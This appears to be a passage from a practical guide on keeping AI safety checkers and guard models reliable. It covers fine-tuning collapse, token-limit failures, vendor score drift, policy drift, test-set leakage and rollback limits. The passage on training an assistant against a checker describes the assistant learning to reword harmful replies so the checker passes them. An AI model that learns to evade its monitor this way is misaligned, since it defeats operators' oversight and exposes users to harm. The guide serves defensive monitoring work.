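An operator can damage a guard model while trying to adapt it. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guard models further on 2,000 harmless examples of general instructions. Granite Guardian went from refusing 17 of 20 harmful prompts to refusing none, and instead wrote text that neither refused nor complied. WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one. Llama Guard deteriorated only partly, according to measurements of its internal numbers.

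The test was small, and it counted refusal phrases, which is a poor measure for guard models because they return verdicts. Training on labelled verdicts may also do less damage than training on general instructions. But Granite Guardian collapsed so completely that even 20 test items were enough to detect it, and there is little excuse for releasing a retrained guard without running a short test first.

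A change of settings can do as much harm as a change of model. Leong found that when the output limit was too low, reasoning models used as checkers used it all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave no valid score in 100 attempts. Software that converts an empty answer into a default score hides this failure. To answer half the time, o3 needed 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts but 117 on harmful prompts with attack text attached. A limit that works in a quick trial with ordinary messages may therefore be too low for the harmful messages the checker is meant to catch. The operator should count empty answers separately and treat each one as a failure of the checker.

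### Perspective API's changing scores

The best-documented case of a vendor's updates changing a hosted checker's scores is Google's Perspective API. A public dataset from 2020, RealToxicityPrompts, contains about 99,000 sentence openings with the scores that Perspective gave them at the time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent the same texts to the service again in February 2023. The number that scored above 0.5, the usual line for "toxic", had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46%. (They give the fall as 49%.)

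Some of the changes were clearly corrections. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one obscene sentence rose from 0.11 to 0.89. But a publisher that chose its threshold in 2020 and changed nothing afterward could have found the service flagging about half as many similar texts.

Comparisons between language models were affected too. HELM, a benchmark that ranks them, scored each model's output when the model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of text rated toxic changed for 13 of its 37 models, which moved 24 models in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place with the same text.

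Google had a mailing list for announcements but warned that the list could not cover every update, and users couldn't call an earlier version. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever new results join old ones. If its scores have changed, the old results need rescoring too. An operator can use this method by sending the same few hundred texts to the vendor every day and checking whether the scores change. Repeating identical texts removes nearly all the chance variation, so even a small shift is noticeable.

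Google says on Perspective API's website that it is closing the service at the end of 2026 because AI has evolved and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It accepted requests for access or higher quotas until February 2026. One forum owner learned of the closure by chance while switching off the Perspective plug-in, according to a thread on the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software. Others in the thread suggested general language models as a replacement.

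Operators who still use Perspective should run it and its replacement on the same messages before the end of the year and save the scores, since nobody can get Perspective's scores after that. They also need a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 can mean something different on another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so operators will still be able to make a rough comparison later, but not on their own traffic.

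### Changes to the policy or its reading

When a company changes its rules, the right verdict on a message can change while the messages stay the same, so monitors that watch the messages have nothing to detect. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured this problem in machine-learning systems that may decline to decide. Monitoring with 2,000 probes detected only 11.3% of such shifts at a severity of 2.5%. Fresh labels revealed the change, but correcting for a 5% shift roughly halved the share of cases the system could decide.

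Rewriting the policy doesn't guarantee that the checker will follow the new version. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request, even when the reply itself contains nothing harmful. Two of their three classifiers had never learned such a rule, and on one dataset their detection rate was about 12 percentage points lower for violations of it than for violations of the rules they had learned.

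Small edits can also have larger effects than the operator intends. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models increasingly detailed versions of a policy, and 95% to 96% of their verdicts never changed. But at a million exchanges a day, even a 1% change is 10,000 verdicts, about twice the number of flags in the example. An operator should therefore run the old and new wording on the same day's traffic and read a sample of the exchanges where the verdicts differ.

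Reviewers can start to read a rule differently even when its text hasn't changed, for instance when new reviewers join. People find fine distinctions in rules hard to judge. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image checkers, reports that human reviewers also misjudged cases in which a small clause changed the right answer. To detect a change in reading, the operator can have reviewers relabel a batch of old items every month without seeing the old labels. If the new labels differ from the old ones much more on one rule than on the others, the company should decide which reading it wants and add examples to the policy.

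### Training the assistant on the checker's verdicts

A developer may train the assistant to produce replies that the checker passes. This makes the assistant safer wherever the checker applies the policy correctly, but it also teaches the assistant the checker's mistakes.

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 harmful replies a day and the checker catches 830. Training then removes nine tenths of those 830 and leaves the other 170 unchanged. The assistant now writes 253 harmful replies a day, a large improvement, but the checker misses 67% of them. In a worse case, training removes only 447 of the 830 and teaches the assistant to reword another 300 so that they pass. The assistant then writes 553 harmful replies a day, and the checker still catches only 83. In both cases, the operator sees daily flags fall from 830 to 83.

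The operator has to give the newly trained assistant a set of harmful requests and have people judge its replies, including the ones the checker passed. If the share of harmful replies falls much less by their count than by the checker's, the assistant has partly learned to write harmful replies that the checker passes. Testing the checker on a fixed test set won't reveal this, because the checker hasn't changed.

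A team can also select less directly for replies that the checker misses, by trying 20 sets of instructions for its assistant and keeping the one with the fewest flags, or by using the checker to filter training data. Among the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models. In an early evaluation, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. A developer who used such a tool for both filtering and grading would remove harmless sentences like this from the training data, then give the model a better grade for avoiding them.

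The best protection is to keep one checker, or a regular supply of human judgements, out of both training and the choice between finished versions. If a developer picks the version that does best on the reserved checker, that checker becomes part of the training too.

### Hiding and renewing part of the test set

People who can see the test items will eventually fit the checker to them. They may do so honestly, by fixing each failure they find, or deliberately, by giving the known items special treatment. Either way, the checker keeps catching 830 of the 1,000 known items while it gets worse on everything else.

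*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares the accuracy of ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% for Qwen3Guard, but by only 6.5 points for one version of Granite Guardian. The new prompts may have been harder as well as unfamiliar, since many disguised harmful requests as business tasks or research.

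Other results vary as widely. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector that scored perfectly on a test that overlapped public data and zero on an unfamiliar one. But *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that removing a contaminated category from one test lowered the share of attacks its model caught only from 80.6% to 78.4%. Operators can't know which case resembles their own unless they test the checker on items its developers have never seen.

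The operator can simply give the engineers 500 items and give the other 500 to someone who doesn't tune the checker. The engineers learn only the total caught in the hidden half. In the example, that total would fall from 415 to 350, a drop of nearly eight standard deviations, so 500 items are still enough to detect the change. If the checker runs on a vendor's servers, every test exposes the items to the vendor, so the operator should send them through an ordinary account and retire them after a few uses.

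To keep the hidden set close to current traffic, the operator might replace a fifth of its items with recent ones each quarter. The new items shouldn't all come from the checker's own flags, because a set built from past catches makes any checker look good. User complaints, attacks found by outside testers and items that only a second checker flagged are better sources. The current checker should judge the old and new sets on the same day, so that the operator doesn't mistake an increase in difficulty for a decline in the checker's performance.

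### A routine

The operator should pin the version of everything that affects a verdict: the assistant, the checker, the policy text, the threshold, the limits on output length and the software that reads the answer. The log should record these versions with each verdict, and attestation can prove which checker ran. The operator should change only one item at a time. If the assistant and the checker must change together, the operator can run the test set on all four combinations of old and new versions to see which change caused a difference.

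The test set should run whenever the assistant or the checker is updated. It should include both harmful requests sent through the assistant and fixed texts sent straight to the checker. If either system is hosted, the test set should also run at least weekly, since the vendor may not announce updates. In the example, a thousand test items add only 0.1% to one day's traffic.

People should also review some traffic that the checker didn't flag. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged exchanges chosen at random and find nothing harmful, the operator can be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than about 1,000 a day. To find misses, reviewers should spend most of their time on exchanges that another system flags. In Leong's tests, Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 attacks that a different classifier had missed. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains or prompts a second model to predict when a guard is wrong,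 and two of its three prompting methods beat trusting the guard on 11 of 13 unfamiliar datasets.

A policy log needs to record the date of each change, the old and new wording, the reason, the person who approved it and a few examples whose verdict should change. The operator then adds those examples to the test set. Without the log, an operator who sees flags double can't tell whether the checker got worse or somebody tightened a rule.

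Finally, the operator should decide before an update what would reverse it, because a team that has worked on a new version for weeks will find reasons to keep it. For the checker in the example, the limits might look like this:

| Measure | Result at launch | Roll back if |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught, out of 1,000 | 830 | Below 800 |
| Acceptable items flagged, out of 10,000 | 40 | Above 60 |
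| Empty or unreadable verdicts, out of 11,000 | 0 | Above 10 |

Sandoval and Topcu used limits of this kind in their simulations. They accepted a repair only if the catch rate was no more than five percentage points lower than before the drift and the share of harmless items blocked was no more than five points higher. Repairs met both limits in 79 of 100 cases. The median case needed 600 labels, which came from a language model standing in for human reviewers. But Sandoval and Topcu tested each repair on only 300 items, which gave the measured catch rate a standard error of 3 to 7 points. An error that large can easily hide a real five-point loss, so the test set should be big enough to detect losses at the limits the operator chooses.

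Each update should always be compared with the result at launch. If each one may catch up to 25 fewer items than the last, five updates can take the checker from 830 to 705 without breaking the rule. Serious categories need their own limits, because a checker could start missing all 20 items about planned violence and still catch 810 overall, which is within the 25-item limit.

To be able to roll back, the operator also has to keep the old version installed and compatible with the current assistant, name a person who can switch to it at any hour, and arrange a substitute if a vendor doesn't offer old versions. Returning to an older checker won't help if the change was in users' messages, and it may reopen a gap that the update had closed. If it would reopen a gap, the operator can keep the new version for the category it was meant to fix and use the old one for everything else until a better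 version passes the test.
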